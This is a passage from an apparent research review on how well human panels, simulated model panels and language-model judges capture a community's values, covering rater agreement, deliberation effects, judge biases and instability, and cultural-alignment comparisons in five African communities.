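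Suppose one forum member would accept any score from 60 to 80 for Reply B, and another any score from 70 to 100. Half of the first member's range lies inside the second's. A randomly placed range as wide as the second would, on average, cover about 30 percent of the first member's range, so the first member's agreement with the second is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Subtracting this chance overlap prevents uncertain raters, whose ranges are wide, from appearing to agree with everyone.

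People rated 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments by Wikipedia editors for toxicity. One set of raters received extra context, such as the comment that an editor was answering. Another set received guidelines that other people had written in groups of two or three after discussing their disagreements. One guideline was that criticism of a policy, rather than a person, isn't toxic.

Context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items, by 21 percent for word pairs and 26 percent for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth, by 22 percent for word pairs and 11 percent for comments, but they had no significant effect on either measure across all items. They were often too narrow or too vague to apply to new cases.

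Even the gains on disputed items may be overestimated. They come from only five of the 50 items, with about five raters each. Chance also helps put items among the most disputed in one round of ratings, so those items will usually look less disputed in the next round even without discussion. The study still supports supplying missing context first and saving discussion for texts that continue to divide people.

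Its design also removes one source of conformity, because the people who used the guidelines had never met the people who wrote them. The users could still have followed a guideline without believing in it, as an employee might follow a company rule.

In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead tested the same people on texts they hadn't discussed. Two medical students rated how accurately models' plain-language summaries described four parts of a medical trial. The students often disagreed, even after the researchers clarified the instructions. The students then discussed their major disagreements, re-rated the earlier summaries separately and rated 15 new ones. The table shows their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats every category as equally likely by chance.

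| Part of the trial | All 75 summaries | 15 new summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Comparison treatment | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Outcomes measured | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that discussion improved agreement. The students had never discussed the new summaries, so they can't have been repeating verdicts they had already agreed on. But with only 15 summaries, each kappa in the last column has a standard error of roughly 0.12 to 0.16, so chance could explain most of the differences. The new summaries may also have been easier to rate, and the study had no comparison group that practised for the same time without discussion.

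Ratings are much weaker evidence of reliability when people have just discussed the same items. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainees labelled 34 remarks, then revised their labels after seeing a reference answer. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.49 to 0.88. *DeliChess* warns that the 0.88 measures how trainees responded to the reference, not how reliably they would label alone. The same warning applies to a panel whose members have just heard each other's views.

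To separate learning from conformity, researchers could randomly assign forum members to reconsider their ratings alone, read other members' reasons without names or vote counts, or discuss the texts in panels. Everyone would then privately rate the same texts again, along with some new ones. If reading the reasons changed ratings as much as discussion did, social pressure would be an unlikely explanation for the changes.

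Another check would be to give several panels the same facts, with some starting with a majority who like Reply B and others with a majority who dislike it. If a good argument persuades people, most panels should move in the same direction, whereas if members follow the majority, each panel should move towards its initial majority.

Several panels are also necessary because members who have talked to one another no longer provide independent ratings. Suppose 40 members meet in five panels of eight, and the final ratings within a panel correlate at 0.5. The number of independent ratings they are worth is

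40 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 8.9.

The average of all 40 ratings is then about as precise as an average from nine people who rated independently. The cultural consensus model also assumes independent answers, so researchers should apply it only to ratings made before the discussion.

### Should the target be current or considered views?

Even if discussion improves panel members' judgements, their new view may differ from the rest of the community's. Researchers then have to decide which view a text should reflect.

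The political scientist James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, is a leading defender of considered views. Ordinary polls often record opinions that people formed with little information or thought. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, studies balanced information, discusses the issue and answers again. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think under better conditions. Fishkin and others expect deliberation to lead to more considered judgements by individuals and better decisions by society, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026).

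The objection is that the panel stops being representative once its members learn things the rest of the community doesn't know. Twelve forum members may represent the other 400 when they arrive, but not after a weekend of reading and discussion. Calling their conclusion "the forum's values" is an untested prediction that the other 400 would reach it too.

The objection is weaker when the panel has only corrected a mistake of fact. If members reject Reply B after learning that a model invented the brother, their new view can reasonably represent the forum's, because the other members would probably want to know this too. But if an eloquent member persuades the panel that the forum should give more advice, only the panel's values have changed, and a judge that used its verdict would approve of replies that most forum members dislike.

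Konya and colleagues aimed for "informed public will", and their final vote by a larger sample partly answers the objection. But those voters also learned about the topic before voting, so the result still doesn't show what the uninformed public thinks. A forum could give the panel's reasons to half of a new sample and no reasons to the other half. The difference between the halves would show how far those reasons persuade people who didn't take part in the discussion.

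The two targets are sometimes close. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, 57.0 percent favoured resuming at the start, 59.3 percent after studying the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day discussion. These figures leave out the undecided, and opposite changes of mind could cancel out, so many more people may have changed their minds than the totals show.

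The easiest solution is to report both ratings. Members' first private ratings estimate the community's current view, and their later ones show what some members think after discussion. The first ratings are better for judging whether a story reflects a congregation as it is, while a forum deciding what kind of replies to allow from now on has good reason to use the later ones.

### Texts that speak for a group

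Some texts, such as a summary of members' opinions, are supposed to state a group's own position. The best-known system for writing them is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), a language model drafts a statement from participants' views, participants rate it, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators.

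Flechtner objects that high ratings don't show that participants considered one another's views. The model may just have produced wording that everyone could accept. This is a good objection to calling the process deliberation, but it matters less for judging whether a text represents a group, because the group's acceptance is direct evidence of that. The greater danger is a statement so vague that nobody can object to it, like the bland line of sympathy that offended neither religious nor secular members. Asking people whether a statement includes what matters most to them would detect this better than asking which statement they prefer.

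*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) addresses a similar question about summaries. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, 3,000 Americans each wrote their opinion on one of ten questions, and five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated how well a summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy.

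Despite the dataset's name, none of these people discussed anything with one another. The models summarised some people's opinions, and other people judged the summaries. A faithful summary of ten opinions could still get a low mark from someone whose opinion was not among them. For a community's own statement, the people it claims to speak for should do the rating.

General-purpose models matched the human ratings poorly, with correlations below 0.4 on every measure. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict a person's ratings from the question, that person's opinion and the summary. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is better but still moderate.

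They then collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, summaries represented people who said it did less well than other people, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. These scores came from DeliberationJudge, so ratings from the minorities themselves would be stronger evidence. The result is still a good reason to report minority members' ratings separately, because most of a group can like a summary that leaves some members out.

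### Can language models simulate a panel?

A simulated panel would cost almost nothing and may work well for questions with a correct answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of models estimated known quantities and evaluated research papers more accurately after discussion, although the gain for papers was small. Judgments about a community's values can't be checked against a known answer, so a simulated panel's judgments have to be compared with those of real people.

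Jang and colleagues made that comparison with the Shin-Kori panel. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real people's answers to the first survey, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and held three rounds of debate in groups of six. In a control condition, the citizens spoke for three rounds without seeing what anyone else said. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

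| Stage | Real panel | GPT-6-luna | Qwen-3.8-flash | Range for all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0 | 69.5 | 89.0 | 28.7–89.0 |
| After information | 59.3 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 34.0–63.3 |
| After debate | 59.2 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 30.6–49.1 |
| After speaking alone | – | 47.6 | 48.6 | 27.9–48.6 |

After the debate, a majority of the simulated citizens in all six models favored stopping construction, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion. Speaking without hearing the others had nearly the same effect, so most of the change didn't come from hearing other participants' arguments. The simulated citizens were less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented the same argument as something the simulated citizen had said earlier, between 81 and 93 percent changed sides.

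The simulated debate was shorter than the real one and had no expert speakers or moderators. This could explain some of the mismatch, but not why five of the six models differed significantly from the panel before receiving any information.

Simulated groups also tend to agree too much. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave models the starting answers of people in 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In two comparisons designed to treat people and models alike, the models reached full agreement about 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. The models' agreement did not indicate whether they were right. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models that graded students' spoken exams gave identical marks 29 percent of the time before seeing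 one another's assessments and 74 percent of the time afterwards. This increase doesn't show that a teacher would agree with the marks.

Flechtner measured whether groups reason together, not just whether they agree. For each pair of participants, the method calculates how closely their views of the relevant considerations correlate, and how closely their rankings of the policy options correlate. The index is

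1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

If two people's considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. If their rankings correlate at only 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the index falls to 0. So two people can score well while disagreeing about policy, as long as they disagree about the considerations to a similar degree.

The study covered 1,980 runs with groups of five simulated participants, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The models' discussions were almost as respectful and well argued as people's, with an average quality score of 2.94 compared with 2.98. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the models' index rose by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people, and it fell on some disputed topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform. The models' views were also only about a third as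 diverse as people's at the start. During discussion, people's views moved closer together, while the models' moved slightly apart.

Most of the simulated groups were copies of one model with the same instructions, so some lack of diversity was inevitable. In a smaller test of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the participants different values drawn from real survey answers. Their starting views were then more diverse than people's, but the index still didn't rise.

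Assigning roles to models didn't help much in a study of expert judgement either. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models were given two experts' original labels and simulated a discussion between them. The models recovered only about half of the judgements that the real experts had agreed on. Their labels depended more on which model was used than on which expert it played.

A simulated panel is therefore a poor source of ratings for a community, but it could help a real panel prepare. Jang and colleagues found that the simulated citizens produced varied arguments for both sides, and suggested using models to collect arguments for people to examine. On the bereavement forum, members might first come across the question of whether the brother in Reply B was real in a model's list of arguments. Jang and colleagues could not test whether these arguments match the ones real people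 make, because their surveys recorded opinions but not reasons. The forum could check this by having members write down their own reasons before they see the model's list.

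## How does a model judge score a text, and how stable are its scores?

Instead of simulating a panel, most researchers give one language model one prompt and have it score one text.

### One judgement, step by step

Suppose the bereavement forum's moderators want a score for Reply A, which offers the widow a journal and a counsellor. They could write a prompt with five parts:

1. The task is to score, from 1 to 7, how well a reply agrees with the forum's values.
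2. Members of the forum are bereaved. They listen before they advise, call the dead by name, write briefly and make suggestions only when asked.
3. A reply scores 1 if it ignores what the person wrote, 4 if it is kind but generic, and 7 if it responds to her details and leaves her room to say more.
4. The widow's post and Reply A follow.
5. The answer should be one sentence of reasoning and then a number.

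The model might output, "The reply is warm, but it makes four suggestions she didn't ask for and never mentions Tom. Score: 3." It might give Reply B a 7 for asking about Tom's tea. The invented brother wouldn't lower that score, because the prompt doesn't mention that a machine wrote the reply. If the moderators added this fact and a rule against made-up experience to the prompt, Reply B's score might drop to 2.

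The model produces a score the same way it produces any other text, by giving each possible next token a probability and picking one. Researchers can use the number it picks, or the probabilities if the provider reveals them. If 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the probability-weighted average is 3.1, which keeps information that would be lost by recording only a 3.

A model judge generates its stated reasoning by the same process as its score. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the score, because the model continues from its own text. Reasoning written afterwards can only justify the score already given. Moderators can use the reasoning to spot where the model misread the rubric, but it doesn't prove why the model gave that score.

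### Scores, choices and panels

A model judge can also compare two replies and choose the better one, rather than score each separately. These pairwise choices are more sensitive to style than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge ranked lower, rewrote it to be more confident, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge evaluate both answers again. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of pairwise choices, but in 9 percent of cases when it scored the answers separately.

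They also compared answers that followed instructions equally well. Pairwise judges called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time, while separate scores were identical 85 to 93 percent of the time. Separate scoring isn't necessarily better at detecting differences in quality, since a judge that gave every text a 6 would be unaffected by flattery but would never identify the better reply. The four judges were open models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Separate scores still suit a forum that must decide whether a reply is good enough to publish.

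A judge can also score a text as a whole or one criterion at a time. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* (Padolsey) describes tests the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2025. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when the prompt included others. Clarity scores also fell by about 3.5 percent on average when clarity came last in the list of criteria.

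Using a separate prompt for each criterion prevents this interference, but researchers must then combine the scores. If Reply A gets 90 for warmth and 10 for listening, the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is 30. The geometric mean suits a forum where warmth can't make up for a failure to listen.

A panel of several models can reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of answers to 29 questions. Their majority verdicts matched on 76 percent of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51, so the winner often depended on which model judged. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Fallback to Frontline* that mixing model families modestly reduced error when models estimated people's opinions, but the mixture was often less accurate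 than the best single model.

### Telling the judge about the community

The easiest way to give a judge knowledge of a community is to assign it a persona, such as "answer as a member of this forum". The model then relies on whatever it learned in training about such people.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested personas in 23 open models, using 7,210 texts that people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on five-point scales. Each model rated the texts without a persona and then with profiles such as "Black" or "woman". The paper compared each model's ratings with those of real raters from each group.

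Without a persona, the models' answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a persona made little difference on average to models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use as judges, although it brought their answers closer to some groups' and further from others'. When these models were told to rate offensiveness as a Black rater, their answers became less similar to Black raters' answers by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the model's answers one step further away on the five-point rating scale.

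The table shows why, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference from the average rater | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The personas exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, showed a nonexistent one for women, and reversed one for Asian raters. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's view of any single text is uncertain, but averages over thousands of texts are much more certain. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also reports that personas often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. A forum persona depends on the same kind of expectation about what members think, although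 a forum isn't a demographic group.

A model may do better if it estimates members' opinions instead of pretending to be a member. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates for 120 comments with the answers of at least 50 people from each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

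A model that matches the accuracy of five women's average answer could save money, but that average is imprecise. If 60 percent of women would call a comment toxic, the average of five women's yes-or-no answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Asking more women would reduce the error, but asking the same model again would mostly repeat its mistake.

The estimates were also less accurate for narrower and less common groups, so they may be less accurate for a small congregation. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made the estimates worse, because the model applied a definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say. Amin and colleagues warn against assuming that their results extend to cultural values.

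Moderators can instead supply the community's own documents. In retrieval, software searches a collection of rules, teachings or past decisions for passages relevant to the text and adds them to the prompt. This reduces guesswork, but retrieval can't find unwritten norms, and the judge may still apply written ones badly. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that models given Reddit forums' rules were only moderately accurate, and did worse on rules specific to a forum than on general ones against incivility and hate speech.

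Examples scored by members can show such norms. The moderators could include ten old replies in the judge's prompt with members' scores and reasons, among them a kind reply that scored badly because it gave advice. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies the idea to individuals, using each rater's examples to simulate their preferences. Earlier research cited by Occhipinti and colleagues gives this approach some support, since people's past ratings predicted their new ones better than demographic labels did. But ten examples can't cover every situation, and they carry over the tastes of whoever scored them. Moderators should also test the judge on replies that aren't in its prompt, since it could copy the scores of those that are.

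### A Christian benchmark built on personas

Gloo, a publicly traded company that sells technology to religious organisations, built a persona-based benchmark and has a product interest in the results. When it launched the benchmark, Gloo (2025) announced that models it had tuned on Christian material scored more than 30 points higher on faith than others.

The benchmark has 807 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes two versions that use the same questions, a general one whose model judges play secular experts and a Christian one. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Christian version is scored. About 57 percent of the questions call for interpretation.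 For these, a judge for each area plays a Christian expert and follows a rubric based on the Nicene Creed. Every judge considers every such answer, so an answer about money can also earn credit for its treatment of faith. The scores are then combined using a geometric mean.

Across 20 models, the average score was 78 on the general version and 61 on the Christian one. For faith, the average fell from 79 to 48. Since both versions use the same questions and calculate scores the same way, the drop comes from the change of persona and rubric. As with The Gospel Coalition's benchmark, the low scores reflect how the models answer by default more than what they know about Christianity.

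In one published example, someone is struggling to forgive a friend. The low-scoring answer calls forgiveness "a powerful tool for your own healing" and suggests a journal and a therapist, much as Reply A does. The high-scoring answer cites the Bible and suggests prayer and a pastor. The evaluation faults the low-scoring answer for not mentioning reconciliation, even though that answer explains that forgiving doesn't mean reconciling if it isn't safe. The high-scoring answer gets credit for a similar point.

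Skytland and colleagues report no check of the judges' scores against scores from Christians. Human experts reviewed only the questions and answer options. The researchers list involving theologians, pastors and lay people in the evaluation as future work, and state that the study involved no human subjects. They compared two OpenAI models as judges on some of the questions and report that both ranked the tested models consistently, but give no figures. The full prompts and questions aren't public, although researchers can request a partial package.

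The method document recommends using the scores only for comparison, but Gloo's launch announcement calls 90 or more "excellent". No published evidence supports that threshold. The benchmark shows that its judges give higher scores to explicitly Christian answers, but it doesn't show that churchgoers would give the same scores.

### Order, labels and wording

Even with a good rubric, details that have nothing to do with a text's values can change a judge's verdict. In Padolsey's pooled results from eight models, judges comparing two responses chose the second about 61 percent of the time. Small changes in the wording or labels, such as writing "(A)" instead of "Response A", could shift such preferences by five to ten percentage points. With one set of labels, an instruction to avoid position bias strengthened the preference for the second response by more than five points.

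The direction of position bias varies between judges, so a fixed correction could make some of them worse. Yagubyan reports that one model's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, though some of that may reflect a real preference for those answers.

Scores also depend on the scale. Padolsey describes an item that averaged 1.68 for sexism on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on a scale from A to E. One possible reason is that high numbers usually mean "good" in the text models learn from, so models tend not to give high numbers for faults. The forum's moderators might do better to ask the judge how well a reply shows listening than how intrusive it is. Padolsey gives no margins of error for these figures, so they are better evidence that the effects exist than of their size for another judge.

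Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also reverse a verdict. In Yagubyan's study, rewording changed the majority outcome in 25 percent of cases, although the test covered only ten questions and two judges.

### Running the same request again

A judge can give different answers to the same prompt. Yagubyan ran every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question, and for 28 percent of questions the figure was above 20 percent. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so clearer cases would probably be more stable. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

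Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, preregistered their audit, fixing the pass marks in advance so they couldn't lower them later. They had planned to use a model judge to study progress on arithmetic problems, but the judge failed its stability checks, so they didn't run that study.

In one check, the judge assessed the same four solutions twice in one session. The two rankings had a median correlation of 0.40, below the required 0.90. In another check, the researchers repeated 100 identical requests to rank ten candidates after at least 24 hours. The complete ranking was the same for 78 of them, below the required 99.

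In a follow-up, rankings matched about 80 percent of the time whether the repeats were on the same day or on different days, so the delay didn't cause the mismatches. Across models from four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74 to 88 percent.

One possible cause of this instability is that providers process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the rounding in a model's calculations. On a dedicated server, Zhu and Zhang found that pairs of full candidate rankings disagreed in 1.3 percent of repeats, and that heavy traffic raised this to 10.8 percent. This shows that traffic can cause instability of the size they saw, but not that it did so at the four providers.

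The failures would matter less for many practical uses. Only about 16 percent of the tasks in the first check included both correct and incorrect solutions, so the judge often had almost nothing to rank. In the next-day check, the top choice stayed the same 95 percent of the time, and the order of any two candidates stayed the same 98.6 percent of the time. A forum that used the judge to pick the best of ten replies would usually get the same one, though the full ranking would change about one time in five.

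Repeating a request and taking the majority verdict works well when the judge gives the same verdict on most runs. If each run has an 80 percent chance of giving the judge's usual verdict, the majority of 11 runs will match it 99 percent of the time. If the chance is only 60 percent, the majority will match it 75 percent of the time. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 runs on average for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95 percent of the time.

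The usual remedies make a judge more consistent, but none of them adds any information about what members think.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair in both orders and combine the results | Preference for a position | Preference for a style, which Tripathi and colleagues found even after using both orders |
| Use neutral labels, such as "ID_123" | Part of the label effect, by 4 to 7 points in Padolsey's tests | Often a noticeable preference for a position |
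| Set the temperature to zero | Random choice of words | Variation from the servers |
| Run the request several times | Chance variation | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Average over several wordings | Dependence on one wording | Mistakes common to all the wordings |
| Use several models | One model's quirks | Mistakes the models share |
| Record the exact model version | Confusion after an announced update | Different answers from the same version |

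### Questions on which people disagree

A judge can also be perfectly consistent on a question that divides people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, a Meta study, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models could take a side or call the question debatable when they wrote an answer. When they acted as judges, they assessed two short arguments, one for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and the researchers counted a tie as neutral.

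On controversial questions, the share of neutral results was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models chose between the arguments than when they wrote answers, and 46 to 68 points lower when they scored the arguments separately. On cultural and social norms, the share was 52 to 71 points lower when they chose between the arguments. When they scored them separately, it was lower for four models but 27 points higher for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

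This doesn't prove that the models have hidden opinions, because a judge could prefer the better argument without preferring its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges attended to the quality of reasoning and presentation. When GPT-4o judged one-word answers instead of arguments, it became extremely neutral, which fits that explanation. The models' neutrality as writers also depended partly on the prompt. In an early test, GPT-4o often took a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option.

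The result still matters for a divided community, because on tasks where the researchers knew how people had answered, the more decisive judges matched the split in people's answers less well. If half of the bereavement forum's members want a mention of prayer and half don't, a pairwise judge may choose the same reply in all 50 runs. Moderators would learn more by asking the model to estimate what share of members would approve of each reply, and checking a few estimates with members. A model that writes balanced answers about prayer may still judge replies about prayer unevenly.

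## How closely do model judges match community members?

A judge that scores consistently may still disagree with the community, and researchers can check this only by having members and judges score the same texts. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in five African communities and measured how far the judges' scores differed from the members'. They also held focus groups, which gave some of the reasons for members' scores.

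### Ratings, focus groups and judges on the same stories

The communities were the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community around Maputo in Mozambique. The 19 raters, whom the researchers call culture representatives, identified with their community, had lived in its region and used its language.

Seven models wrote 199 stories, about 40 for each community, in which an invented person with type 2 diabetes learns to eat better or exercise more. Each story had four short paragraphs, and an image model drew a picture for each one. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English, because people in these places mostly use those languages for formal writing. The study therefore can't show how well judges handle a whole text in Luo or Hausa.

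The representatives first practised on 20 stories and talked through their disagreements. Each then worked alone on the stories about their own community, marking the words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong before scoring each story from 0 to 100. Afterwards, each community held three focus groups of about two hours, making 15 in all. They discussed the stories they had agreed on, then the ones they had disagreed on, and finally the whole set.

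From these discussions, the researchers identified eight ways in which a story can fail a community.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A detail from another community replaces the right one | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
| Hallucination | The story invents a practice or meaning | *Umxhentso*, a traditional dance, described as a food |
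| Norm violation | Someone does what the community finds disrespectful | Wearing a hat to a hospital consultation in Mozambique |
| Register conflation | The language variety or tone is wrong | Mozambican characters whose Portuguese sounds Brazilian |
| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no connection to the rest | A lone Kikuyu name among details from other cultures |
| Omission | Nothing is wrong, but nothing belongs to the community either | "A story anybody from any culture could narrate" |
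| Cross-modal inconsistency | The text and the picture contradict each other | Settings or identities that don't match |
| Stereotyping | One narrow image stands for everyone | The same visual cliché in many pictures |

A judge could catch some of these mistakes with a dictionary, which would show that *umxhentso* is a dance. Omissions are harder to catch because no single sentence is wrong. A judge that searches for errors will find none, and one that counts references to the community may accept a name and a local dish as enough.

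### Five communities, five different results

Ochieng and colleagues gave the stories and pictures to five model judges: GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Each judge scored every story three times, and the researchers averaged the results. The prompt explained the scale and listed kinds of cultural detail to look for but contained no examples that members had scored.

In the table, agreement among representatives is the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation for a single rater. The last two columns compare the five judges' scores with the representatives' average.

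| Community | Representatives | Their agreement | Their mean score | Judges' correlation with them | Judges' score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

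For the Luo stories, any of the five judges would have been a reasonable substitute for the representatives. For the AmaXhosa stories, none of the correlations was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 25 comparisons. The judges may still have done better than guessing, because with only 40 stories a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.47 to be significant. The best judge's correlation was 0.40, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Even 0.6 would be far below the Luo figures.

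The AmaXhosa results also show that a model judge can have a small score bias and still agree poorly with community members on individual stories. GPT-5.5's average score for these stories matched the representatives' average to the nearest point, but its correlation with their scores was only 0.28.

The Xichangana scores had the largest bias. Representatives found almost all of these stories inadequate, giving them an average score of 24.5 with a standard deviation of 4.5, while the judges' averages were between 60 and 69. A health service that published every story scoring at least 50 would reject nearly all of them if it used the representatives' scores, but accept many if it used the judges' scores. The narrow spread of the representatives' scores also helps explain their low agreement, since they mostly differed over how bad each story was.

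The focus groups suggest one reason for the gap. One participant objected to the frequent gerunds, which are typical of Brazilian Portuguese, and another found no cultural markers in a story. A judge that treats all fluent Portuguese alike would miss the problem with the gerunds. But only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, so the study can't separate the effects of language and community. The researchers also warn against reading the gap as a measure of how difficult a culture is. Having the same people rate English versions of the stories would help separate the two effects.

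The representatives and judges also used slightly different scales. For the highest scores, the representatives' scale required authenticity in relation to the community, while the judges' scale required full relevance to the question behind the story, such as how to eat well on a tight budget. A judge could therefore score a helpful but generic story higher than a representative would. But the two scales were the same for all five communities, so this difference can't explain why the bias was so much larger for one of them.

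Judges and representatives also based their scores on different parts of the stories. The passages that pairs of representatives marked as culturally fitting matched with an average F1 of 0.42. The judges' passages matched the representatives' with an F1 of 0.22, even when partial overlap counted. Some of this gap arose because judges tended to mark whole sentences where people marked short phrases. Repeated runs of the judging matched each other at 0.78, so the judges were much more consistent with themselves than with the representatives.

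Ochieng and colleagues acknowledge that 19 people can't represent the variety within five communities. All were under 45, and the two AmaXhosa representatives were both women aged 25 to 29, so no elders rated stories in which respect for elders might matter. The results may also differ for topics other than diabetes or with other judge prompts.

### Other comparisons of judges with people

Six other studies help to show whether these results are typical:

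- Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, had models explain Igbo customs and proverbs.
- Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025), in *DIWALI*, had models rewrite American maths problems for Indian readers.
- Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, had models explain how to act in situations from many cultures, or why some behaviour was acceptable there.
- Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, had models answer questions about values as members of Singaporean subgroups.
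- Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, had models give advice on everyday situations in 75 countries.
- *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judges can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice.

| Study | Who the raters were | Number of raters | What they judged | Agreement among people | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochieng and colleagues | Members of five African communities | 19 | 199 illustrated stories | Intraclass correlation 0.33 to 0.81 | Pearson 0.26 to 0.89 |
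| Uzor and colleagues | A native-speaking Igbo linguist | 1 | 1,238 explanations | Impossible to measure with one rater | Weighted kappa 0.83 for language, below 0.12 for cultural accuracy |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Research students from five parts of India | 5 | 350 rewritten maths problems | Kappa 0.21 to 0.59 | Judges about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher on a 0-to-5 scale |
| Vo and Koyejo | Trained annotators | 3 | 400 explanations | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 to 0.79 | Pearson 0.72 to 0.81 |
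| Tan and colleagues | Singaporeans or long-term residents | 3 | 100 pairs of answers | Weighted kappa 0.61 for values, 0.39 for persona | Weighted kappa 0.63 for values, 0.32 for persona |
| Arif and colleagues | Annotators | 3 | 65 answers, with 105 labels | 0.78 on a related task, checking the scenarios | Kappa 0.72 and 0.73 |
| *JuICE* | Native speakers in four countries | 44 | Errors in 1,050 responses | Raters had to agree on every error kept | Best F1 0.51 |

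The last column can't serve as a league table because the statistics measure different things.

### Written norms and lived detail

Model judges may be better at checking a text against a stated value or documented norm than at recognising authentic detail. The Singapore study seems to support this. Three people and a judge from the Mistral family compared pairs of answers written for personas such as "Chinese, Buddhist". For values, they chose the answer that better matched the subgroup's most common response in the World Values Survey, and for persona, the one whose tone and reasoning seemed more authentic. The judge's agreement with people was 0.631 on values and 0.318 on persona.

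However, people's agreement with one another also fell, from 0.605 on values to 0.388 on persona, so most of the judge's drop reflects how hard the persona question is for anyone. The judge was only 0.07 worse than people on persona, and with 100 comparisons that difference could easily be chance.

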